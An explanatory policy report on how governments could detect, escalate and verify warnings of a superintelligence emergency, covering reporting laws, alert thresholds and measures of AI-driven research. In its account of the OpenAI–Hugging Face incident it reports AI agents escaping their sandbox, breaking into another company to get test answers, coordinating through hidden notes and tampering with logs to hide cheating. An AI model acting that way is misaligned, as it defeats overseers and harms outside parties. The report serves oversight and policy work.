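# How a government could convene frontier AI developers in an emergency about superintelligence

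## What a superintelligence emergency would be

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms the best human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. No company had announced such a system by early December 2026. A superintelligence emergency would begin when a head of government received a credible warning that a company had built a superintelligence or was about to, or that an advanced system had escaped its developer's control. Officials would then have to decide, perhaps within days, what to ask a handful of private companies to do, and determine what they could compel them to do. Most of the companies are American, so the US government's decisions would matter most, though the consequences would reach every country.

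Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. The weights are computer files, so someone could copy them and take them out of the building. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, and the developer cannot recall the copy.

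Developers often use their models inside the company before releasing them to the public, or without ever releasing them. This is called internal deployment, and it makes the products on sale a poor guide to what a developer already has. The most important internal use here is automated AI research, in which AI systems design and improve AI systems by writing the code, choosing the experiments and interpreting the results. If each improved system then does the next round of research faster, progress accelerates. This is called recursive self-improvement, and its most rapid form is called an intelligence explosion. OpenAI reported early signs of recursive self-improvement in present systems in a policy proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

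Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. A program that misbehaves until an engineer switches it off does not meet this definition, even if its behavior is alarming. Loss of control does not require superintelligence, since a less capable system could also be very hard to stop once enough copies of it were running in enough places.

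### Five different emergencies

A warning about superintelligence could refer to at least five different events. None has happened at full scale, so estimates of how much time each would leave to respond are inferences.

The easiest emergency to manage would probably be one in which a developer itself reports a sudden jump in capability. Jim Mitre of RAND, a US policy research institute, described a version of this to a Senate subcommittee in March 2025. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked what the government would do if a company announced that its next model could supply the equivalent of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of human programmers. Such a model might find weaknesses in an enemy's computer systems so well that its owner could win a conflict with a single opening cyberattack. But the model would still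 be in the developer's data centres, and the government would have until the company released it or put it to serious use, which could be weeks. An order that President Trump signed in June 2026 invites developers to give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Because the 30 days are counted back from a release, this gives the government no notice of a model that a company keeps for itself.

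AI research could also speed up beyond human supervision, and there may be no single event to report. As the AI systems propose more work each month, the staff checking it would at some point be approving work they had not followed. A flaw in one generation of models could then pass into the next before anyone noticed it. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks no single current method has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, according to Patel's (2026) summary of an interview with him in *Paul Christiano*. The hope is that AI systems will find the solution during the intelligence explosion, but people would then be relying on the systems most when they were least able to check them. The time available is probably months. In a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, superintelligence arrives in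 about a year if better software alone can sustain the acceleration, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The company could decide to stop at any point in that period.

If a system escapes control, officials may have only hours. AI agents have already got out of test environments and into outside systems, including in the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A far more capable system might copy its own weights to computers elsewhere, and shutting down the original would then achieve little. However, the largest models need a great deal of specialised hardware, so a copy could run only where that hardware was available. According to Patel, Christiano thinks isolation gives less protection than it seems to, because even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left humans very little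 chance of competing with it or controlling it.

When model weights are stolen, the loss is complete once they are copied, though the developer may not learn of it until much later. The thief still has to assemble the computing power to run the model, so the immediate danger could be days or weeks away. Theft is urgent because it affects everybody's choices afterwards. Christiano argues that if China took the weights during an intelligence explosion, American companies could no longer slow down, even if they saw their own models going wrong. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think that in the near future China could probably steal the method for training an automated researcher, and perhaps the weights too.

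Finally, an intelligence service might find that a rival state is ahead. Mitre listed this "technological surprise" among the contingencies for which the US government should have plans. How long a government had to respond would depend on what the rival did with its lead and how good the intelligence was, and neither would be clear on the first day. A hasty response could also be dangerous because, as Mitre warned the senators, pursuing superiority could set off the conflict it was meant to deter. For China, the rival state would be the United States. Countries with no leading developer are used to foreign companies being ahead, so for them the emergency would be how far ahead one had got.

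These events could happen together, or one could cause another, but they call for conflicting responses. The obvious response to an escape is to shut systems down, and to a theft, to cut off access while investigators find out what was taken. News that a rival is ahead would instead be a reason to give the companies more computing power and fewer restraints. An official told only that there is "a superintelligence emergency" therefore can't know whether the companies should stop or speed up.

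### Why officials would depend on the companies

Mitre told the Senate that one of the difficulties with advanced AI is that government is not developing the technology. By contrast, governments built the first nuclear weapons and employed the people who understood them. The strongest AI models run on computers that their developers own or rent. These few companies also employ most of the specialists who could say what a model can do or why it behaved as it did. They keep the records an investigator would want first: the logs of what the model did, the test results, and the list of who had access to the weights.

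OpenAI wrote in June 2026 that policymakers have "limited visibility" into recursive self-improvement and lack reliable ways to measure it. This admission is more persuasive because OpenAI benefits from that gap. The company wanted Congress to strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced models, by giving it permanent legal standing, the power to hire technical staff quickly at competitive pay, and access to classified computers large enough to test frontier models. These requests suggest that CAISI lacked all three. OpenAI has an interest in how any such body is designed, and it proposed that CAISI should recommend safeguards but have no power to block a release.

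Access under the June 2026 order is voluntary, and the order rules out any mandatory licensing scheme. Officials could therefore have to ask the company they suspect whether their suspicion is right. Companies also depend on the government. OpenAI's own paper lists classified intelligence and expertise in nuclear, chemical and biological defence among the things no private company can replicate. The government may know more than the developer in a theft or an alarm about a rival state, but it would almost certainly know less in a capability jump or an escape. The United Kingdom has its own testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), and US companies cooperate with it. A government with no such body and no leading developer would depend on foreign companies and on whatever information the US government chose to share.

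### How soon it could happen

Forecasters disagree by decades, and part of the disagreement comes from their forecasting different things.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved the most in late 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had barely changed the group's dates in August. In a new update on 10 November, all the authors forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would likely arrive in 2027. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is in effect superintelligence, would arrive before 2028. They changed their minds mainly because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice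 as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one they now infer. They published in haste and said their modelling might contain errors, but they doubted that these would overturn the conclusions.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. In a conversation with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Patel (2026) noted in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that the two agreed on more than expected, including that the gap between their probabilities was not huge and that the world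 needed a plan in either case. Even Erdil's estimate supports planning, because a one-in-five chance of almost any other kind of disaster in little more than two years would justify serious preparation.

Some forecasts are later still. In a survey from April and May 2026, LEAP, a panel of experts and practised forecasters, gave a median of 2050 for AI that surpasses the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks at no more than five times the human cost (Lee, 2026, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*). The panel answered before the evidence that led others to revise their forecasts in the autumn, and recent experience counts against slow forecasts in general. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. The forecasters with the best record on world events had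 missed by the most, while company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Good predictions over 18 months don't show that anyone can reliably forecast superintelligence, but they give officials a reason not to dismiss the early dates as salesmanship.

This spread of opinion makes it hard to say when an emergency has begun. Investigators can in principle date a theft or an escape whatever they believe about the future, but identifying a capability jump or a runaway in research means judging a trend. Suppose a developer tells the government that its models have doubled the speed of its research. An official who shares Kokotajlo's expectations would consider that the emergency and think there may be a year left. An official who shares Erdil's could see the same figure as another step in a process that will probably continue until 2040. The thresholds offer little help, because no test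 shows that a company would prefer to dismiss its human researchers, and by the time a company did dismiss them, it would be too late to act usefully.

Some people think that moment is already here. In November, Lifland and colleagues called for an urgent pause or a substantial slowing of frontier development. In early December, Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a "national emergency", which had no legal force but which an ordinary reader could mistake for an official declaration. A government that waited for forecasters to agree would still be waiting when the event happened. Matan Chorev and Joel Predd of RAND recommend planning without that agreement in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025). They point out that the September 11 attacks and the invasion of Ukraine overturned the plans of presidents who could see the underlying forces but had not prepared for where they led.

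### "Super Intelligence" in official language

An American warning would face a further difficulty because the US government now uses "superintelligence" to mean artificial intelligence in general. On 29 September 2026, the day company heads met President Trump at the White House, he signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). This executive order requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence" in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Statutes keep the old term, and existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026).

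The order defines superintelligence using the existing definition of artificial intelligence in US law, which Giella (2026) quotes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. That definition covers a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that humans set, so it would include a program that recommends films. The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a definition to Congress, with a deadline of 28 November. On 6 December, Giella was still giving the existing definition.

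Agencies have adopted the phrase unevenly. The State Department calls an economic security programme its flagship effort on Super Intelligence, but uses "AI" four times later on the same page. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to reserve "SI" for models close to superintelligence in the older sense. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on "superintelligence" six days before the order. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) shows that they meant one type of AI, but under the order's usage their wording would ban the whole industry.

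In an emergency, the ambiguity could cause a false alarm or a missed warning. A memo reporting "unauthorised access to a Super Intelligence system at a US developer" might mean that a foreign service has stolen extremely dangerous software, or that someone has broken into a customer-service chatbot. A reader who has seen the phrase on routine paperwork for months is more likely to assume the second. The body that might receive the memo also has a confusing name. In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Giella reports that the group has recently been issuing guidance on AI compliance, although its name suggests a unit for superintelligence emergencies.

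Capital letters cannot reliably mark the distinction, because they are lost in a telephone call and Chinese writing has none. The US government also does not use them consistently. Its website, *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan*, describes the United States as being in a race for "global dominance in super intelligence", in lower case. An American reader may take that as a slogan about the technology industry, but an analyst in Beijing could reasonably take it as a declared aim to build the very system this emergency would be about, and might interpret a later American warning accordingly. The safest warning would omit the word and state which company has the system, what the system can do that the best human experts cannot, who holds the weights, and whether anyone can still switch it off.

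## How a warning reaches the head of government

A president can act on a warning only if someone who has the facts reports them and everyone in between passes them on. A developer's own staff are usually the first to know. The information can leave the company in a legally required report, a call from the chief executive or a complaint by a worried employee. Officials may also learn of the danger through a government tester or an intelligence agency. A company harmed by an AI system may report the harm without knowing whose system caused it. The main reporting laws, in California, New York and the European Union, do not require anyone to tell a head of government.

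### What the law makes developers report

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so the American duties come from the states.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident" | The same | A "serious incident" |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
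| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| Must the recipient tell the national leadership? | No | No | No |

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

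- Someone gains unauthorised access to the model weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to elicit it does not count.

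A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades control, or acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

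When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which can be a law enforcement or public safety agency. Read literally, this rule covers only critical safety incidents, and a loss of control counts as one once it has caused death or injury. The company might therefore not have to report within 24 hours that an escaped system was about to kill someone, if the system had not yet hurt anyone or deceived its developer.

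The report need only give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a plain description of the incident and whether it involved internal use of the model. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the emergency office's page on the law, links to a confidential portal where companies and members of the public can file. Under the reporting section, which the legal reference site Counsel Stack reproduces, the emergency office or the state's Attorney General "may transmit" a report to the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, but neither has to. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. A warning about superintelligence would probably raise all four, giving a cautious official a lawful reason to withhold it.

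The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's definition of a critical safety incident and its 24-hour rule. The 72-hour reporting period starts when the company determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so, so it can't wait to finish its investigation. The receiving office may pass reports to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois defines a critical safety incident in the same way (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026).

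In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to report serious incidents. These are incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice, whose signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sets the deadlines. Signatories promise a first report within two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The code treats the theft of model weights as a cybersecurity breach, so it covers a theft even if nobody has been hurt, unlike the American laws. However, the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and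 a superintelligence warning could easily concern a model at that stage. Arnold and Llerena note that the Commission may share confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements, so a report could reach the US government, but again only if officials chose to send it.

Few superintelligence emergencies would trigger the American reporting duties in time. A developer would have no incident to report if its model suddenly outperformed every human expert, or if its automated research moved faster than its staff could follow, because ability alone is not an incident. The closest thing to an early warning is a requirement that developers with annual revenue above $500 million send both states a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries could arrive in time if research took about a year to accelerate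 to superintelligence. But Arnold and Llerena warn that this kind of duty gives companies a reason to assess less unless there are minimum standards for the assessments.

### Warnings that take another route

An AI developer's chief executive can skip every intermediate office by calling the president, the chief of staff or the science adviser. This is probably the fastest route, but the executive has to learn of the problem and decide that the government should know. After a hacker broke into OpenAI in April 2023, executives assumed the intruder was a private individual and did not tell the FBI, according to The Blaze's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets in 2023*, which cites press reports.

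Officials may also not believe the caller. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made three calls to persuade officials that a way around the safeguards on its newest models was less serious than they feared. They were unconvinced and cited a finding by Amazon (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*). Amodei was trying to reassure officials, but a chief executive warning them of a danger would also meet suspicion. When OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru called the announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing" (Combs 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*).

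California's SB 53 gives employees real but narrow protection. It bars developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. In court, if the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

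An engineer who runs experiments and notices that the models now do most of the thinking may not be a covered employee. California's general whistleblower law protects other staff who report violations, but a leap in capability breaks no law. Large developers must also offer covered employees an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the person who complained. The developer has to share these complaints with its directors and officers only once a quarter, which is far too slow for an emergency. The statute does not name a federal agency that must listen, and an employee who contacted the wrong one might get no further. Some staff have gone public instead. Mission Local reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for a slowdown, and that an Anthropic researcher resigned publicly over safety. A president would hear of such protests through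 the news, among many other stories.

A warning from a government tester is more likely to be believed. An alarming result from CAISI would normally pass through the Commerce Department's leadership before reaching the White House. In Britain, a result from AISI would go through the science and technology ministry to the prime minister. But either body could miss a model that its developer doesn't plan to release, and the model that did most of the hacking in July was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Even an alarming finding from a tester can sound like research news. For example, AISI had found that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were increasingly able to sustain long cyber operations. OpenAI noted this finding in the same announcement that disclosed GPT-5.6 Sol's part in a real one.

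Intelligence agencies brief the president regularly. They would be the most likely source of a warning about a rival state or an unnoticed theft, but US law restricts spying on American companies. A report could stall if analysts cannot tell whether a claimed capability is real, or if secrecy rules keep it from the technical specialists who could.

A harmed company usually calls the police, who will treat the matter as a crime. The company can describe the attack but may not know who the attacker is. Hugging Face knew in July that an autonomous AI system had broken in, but it did not know whose system it was. Many experts assumed that a foreign government was testing the company's defences, according to *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (Bailey, 2026). A president acting on that guess would have prepared for a confrontation with another country while the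 system responsible was running in an American company's data centre.

### Who knew what in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

While OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, groups of AI agents running on those models broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. The break-in is the best-documented example of how slowly knowledge of such incidents can spread.

In its August technical report, OpenAI dates the first signs to 8 May, when an agent in a training run tried and failed to get forbidden internet access. Within days, agents were leaving notes for one another. Investigators pieced much of this together afterwards, so staff may not have known about it at the time. But around 26 May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to an evaluation and advised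 that stopping the run was unnecessary. After another alert on 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal system, and took the system offline. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and published an account on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's staff began investigating another alert on 19 July, and on 20 July they compared evidence with Hugging Face and linked the intrusion to the agents. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. It stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, and found and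 shut down one more version from the same family on 29 July.

It is less clear when officials learned that the attacker came from OpenAI. On 23 July a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been briefed, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026), which does not say when. The FBI would not tell Combs whether OpenAI had contacted it. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but again gave no date. OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July, so the White House must have learned of it within about three days, and most of the delay was inside the company.

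The state's view is that no law required a report at the time, but the deadlines are still useful for comparison. The table shows when a report would have been due if each date had counted as the day a reportable incident was discovered.

| Date of discovery | New York, 72 hours | EU code, 5 days | California, 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May: a team sees forbidden internet use | 29 May | 31 May | 10 June |
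| 27 June: a monitoring tool raises an alert | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| 5 July: responders find the internal compromise | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
| 20 July: OpenAI makes the link to Hugging Face | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

If the deadlines are counted from 20 July, OpenAI's public disclosure came before all of them. If they are counted from 5 July, the New York and EU reports would have been due before the agents broke into Hugging Face, and California's a week after the break-in ended. The starting date therefore matters more than whether the deadline is three days or 15. A company that doesn't recognise what it has seen can meet a very short deadline and still report too late.

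California's emergency office concluded that the incident fell outside SB 53. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told legislators on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. Arnold and Llerena had reached a similar but more tentative view in July. Three of the law's four categories of incident require actual harm, and nobody had been killed or injured. The fourth covers deception, and the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In the August technical report, OpenAI found that models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs to hide their cheating. This makes the case for a legal duty to report stronger than it looked when Snow spoke, though someone would still have to show that the episode demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. The law excludes tests designed to elicit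 deception, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so KQED's explanation that the law excludes this kind of evaluation seems too broad.

People also disagree about how much OpenAI knew and when. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI told Mission Local that this was an "open question". The company concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI first credited its own security team with discovering the activity, but according to its later timeline, the alert came six days after the intrusion ended. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, independently examined the agents' behaviour, but only between 26 June and 13 July. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to investigate its safeguards or how well it had responded. Representative Greg Casar complained that the company had not released the logs he requested.

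In a letter of 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) alleged a "more sprawling and significant campaign" than OpenAI had disclosed, in which agents hijacked public websites to coordinate. According to Mission Local, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, and the public learned of this only months later. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its models may have targeted government websites (DiMolfetta, 2026). Governments, including those of countries with no frontier developer, may therefore be victims of such an incident and still be among the last to learn of it.

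### When to wake a leader

Everyone who handles a warning applies a threshold, written or not, as the staff did when they let the evaluation continue on 27 June. These decisions compound. If a true warning must pass through five people, and each independently has an 80% chance of passing it on, only about a third of such warnings will reach the leader (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

That suggests setting every threshold low, and so does a simple calculation. Let *p* be the probability that a warning is true, *L* the loss that an early response would prevent and *C* the harm a false alarm would do. Waking the leader is worthwhile when *p* × *L* exceeds *C*, or equivalently when *p* exceeds *C*/*L*. If *L* is a catastrophe and *C* is a lost night's sleep, even a warning that is very unlikely to be true seems to justify the call.

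*C* grows with use. True emergencies are rare, so even a good filter produces mostly false alarms. Imagine 200 serious alerts at AI companies, of which one marks a real emergency. A filter that catches 90% of real emergencies and wrongly passes 5% of the other alerts would result in about 11 calls to the leader, ten of them false alarms. By the fifth, the leader might reasonably have told an aide to handle them. Suppose a stricter filter wrongly passed only 0.5% but caught only 60% of real emergencies. It would cause about one false alarm, so the leader would trust the calls, but four in ten real emergencies would go unreported. These numbers are invented, and nobody has enough experience to supply real ones.

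Alerts were already frequent in 2026. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in a day after describing a separate escape, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own models. Waking the president for each incident would have meant waking him several times for events that were serious but did not involve superintelligence. Yet five senators thought the administration had been too passive over Hugging Face. They also accused it of overreacting in June, when it cut off foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's newest models, CyberScoop reports. Critics will probably find fault with any single threshold for alerting the president.

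It would be better to set a low threshold for telling a duty officer, which takes little effort, and a much higher one for waking the president. California's emergency office defends its high threshold, telling Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Arnold and Llerena reply that a high threshold makes little sense for such a brief report. Under the law, a company has to establish that an incident was deceptive or dangerous before reporting it, even though the purpose of reporting is to find that out. If reporting quickly would interfere with containing the problem, Arnold and Llerena suggest that the company send a simple notice at once and the details later. After the incident, OpenAI asked California to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

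A low bar for reporting would work only if companies were willing to report, and companies that disclose incidents currently risk investigation. OpenAI's disclosure led to a Senate investigation and, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports, a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general. A company that had kept a similar incident quiet would have avoided both. Mandatory, confidential reporting would reduce the advantage of staying quiet, because every developer would have to report.

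How much evidence the leader needs before acting should depend on how quickly the danger grows and whether anyone can undo it. If a system may be copying itself to outside computers, or a thief may still be removing the weights, weak evidence should be enough, because waiting for certainty could use up the only hours in which a response would help. A surprising test result from a model still inside its data centre can usually wait a day while a second team repeats the test, provided the developer stops using the model in the meantime.

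Two independent reports that fit together should also count for more than either one alone. On 16 July Hugging Face knew that an unidentified AI system had attacked it. OpenAI's responders had known since 5 July that their own agents had taken over an internal system. Neither company connected the two incidents until 20 July. An official who had received both reports might have connected them on 16 July, but only if OpenAI's reporting threshold had been low enough to include an incident that had not yet harmed anyone outside the company.

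## What developers know and how officials can check it

After a warning, officials will need facts that only the developer has: what its unreleased models can do, how much of its research those models carry out, how many copies are running and with what access, how well it guards the weights, what its monitoring has found, and whether it can stop the system. The developer should have records on all six. It could send some within minutes, but others would take weeks to interpret. It also has reasons to present the facts favourably, so officials need ways to check them.

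### The records to ask for

| What officials need to know | Records that would show it | Likely time to produce them |
|---|---|---|
| What unreleased models can do | Internal test scores, including those of half-trained models | Hours for existing scores, days or weeks for new tests |
| How much research AI carries out | Code history, logs of AI use, computing budgets, staff surveys | A day for raw figures, weeks for a reliable estimate |
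| How many copies run, and with what access | The list of jobs on the company's computers, and the accounts and permissions its agents hold | Minutes to hours, longer for rented computers |
| How well the company guards the weights | The list of people and programs able to read them, and logs of file access and outgoing traffic | Hours for the list, weeks to look for a past theft |
| What monitoring has found | Alerts, the full transcripts behind them, and the notes of the staff who closed them | Hours for the alerts, weeks for a full account |
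| Whether the company can stop the system | Records of shutdown drills, and a live demonstration | Hours, if staff have rehearsed |

These times are rough estimates and assume a cooperative company. Officials might need legal powers to get the same records from an unwilling one.

The list of running copies goes out of date fastest, so officials should ask for it first. It may also be wrong. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped all use of the main version of the model, then found another version four days later. Each copy's permissions matter as much as the number of copies. A thousand copies that can only answer questions are less worrying than one that can start jobs on the company's training computers.

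Records of who accessed the model weights are the hardest to interpret. A thief who uses an employee's account looks like that employee in the logs, and an empty log may only mean nobody was recording access. Officials also can't tell from documents whether a company can stop a system. They would have to watch staff do it and then check that no copies had restarted elsewhere.

Some of these records exist. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied on internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. METR noted in a review that none of these were public.

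### Published measures of automated research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which might overrate work by other copies of themselves or miss decisions that people made in conversation and never wrote down. Officials could test for these errors by asking outside researchers to rate a random sample of the same work without seeing the models' ratings.

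The share of work that Claude leads also doesn't measure how much faster the company is moving. If Claude led only the easiest quarter of the work, the company might be barely faster than before. Its pace could double, however, if models helped with every project, even without leading any of them.

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July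 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. "Less than two" and "roughly two" are both fair descriptions of 1.97, but only the second would alarm a reader. Officials should therefore ask for the number, its range and the calculation behind it.

METR did that review as part of a longer assessment inside Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held about 15 interviews and examined data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. Since October 2025, the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence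 interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than rival models.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the METR team thought AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. The speed-up came mainly from AI helping researchers. According to a summary by Globaia, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself. A government trying to tell whether research had moved beyond human supervision would want to know when AI could make such contributions.

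Staff surveys are quicker, but they are weak evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it criticised the survey's small sample and the framing and coarseness of its questions. Earlier METR research had also found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Even with an accurate survey, officials would still have to work out how much faster staff must work for the whole company to move twice as fast. Anthropic estimated that this would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that staff working about five times as fast would be enough. If the fourfold gain in the title were real, Anthropic could be almost at double its pace by Redwood's conversion but far from it by its own.

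Outside researchers can also compare models with people directly. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how well models choose experiments and draw conclusions from them. They set eight AI research tasks. On each, a model or a human expert decided which experiments to run, and the same AI coding agent carried them out on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Every attempt had at most 40 hours of chip time and 120 hours in all. The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and took the best expert attempt as the human standard. They then calculated a compute multiplier:

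compute multiplier = chip time the expert needed ÷ chip time the model needed to reach the same score

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it would need about 17 hours to match what took the expert 40. Since December 2025, the multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before then. However, the quality of their final results, regardless of the time taken, has doubled about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

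TasteVal leaves out much of what researchers do. The tasks supplied the problem, so the models never had to choose one worth solving, and nearly all the runs came with a clear score to aim at. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half, though four tasks were too few for a statistically significant result. They also checked 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a structural component that was new to the literature. On the other hand, an average run by Opus 5.5 cost $282, against $9,123 for an expert. A developer might get considerably more out of the model by spending as much on it as on the expert, and might also have a stronger model that outsiders have never tested.

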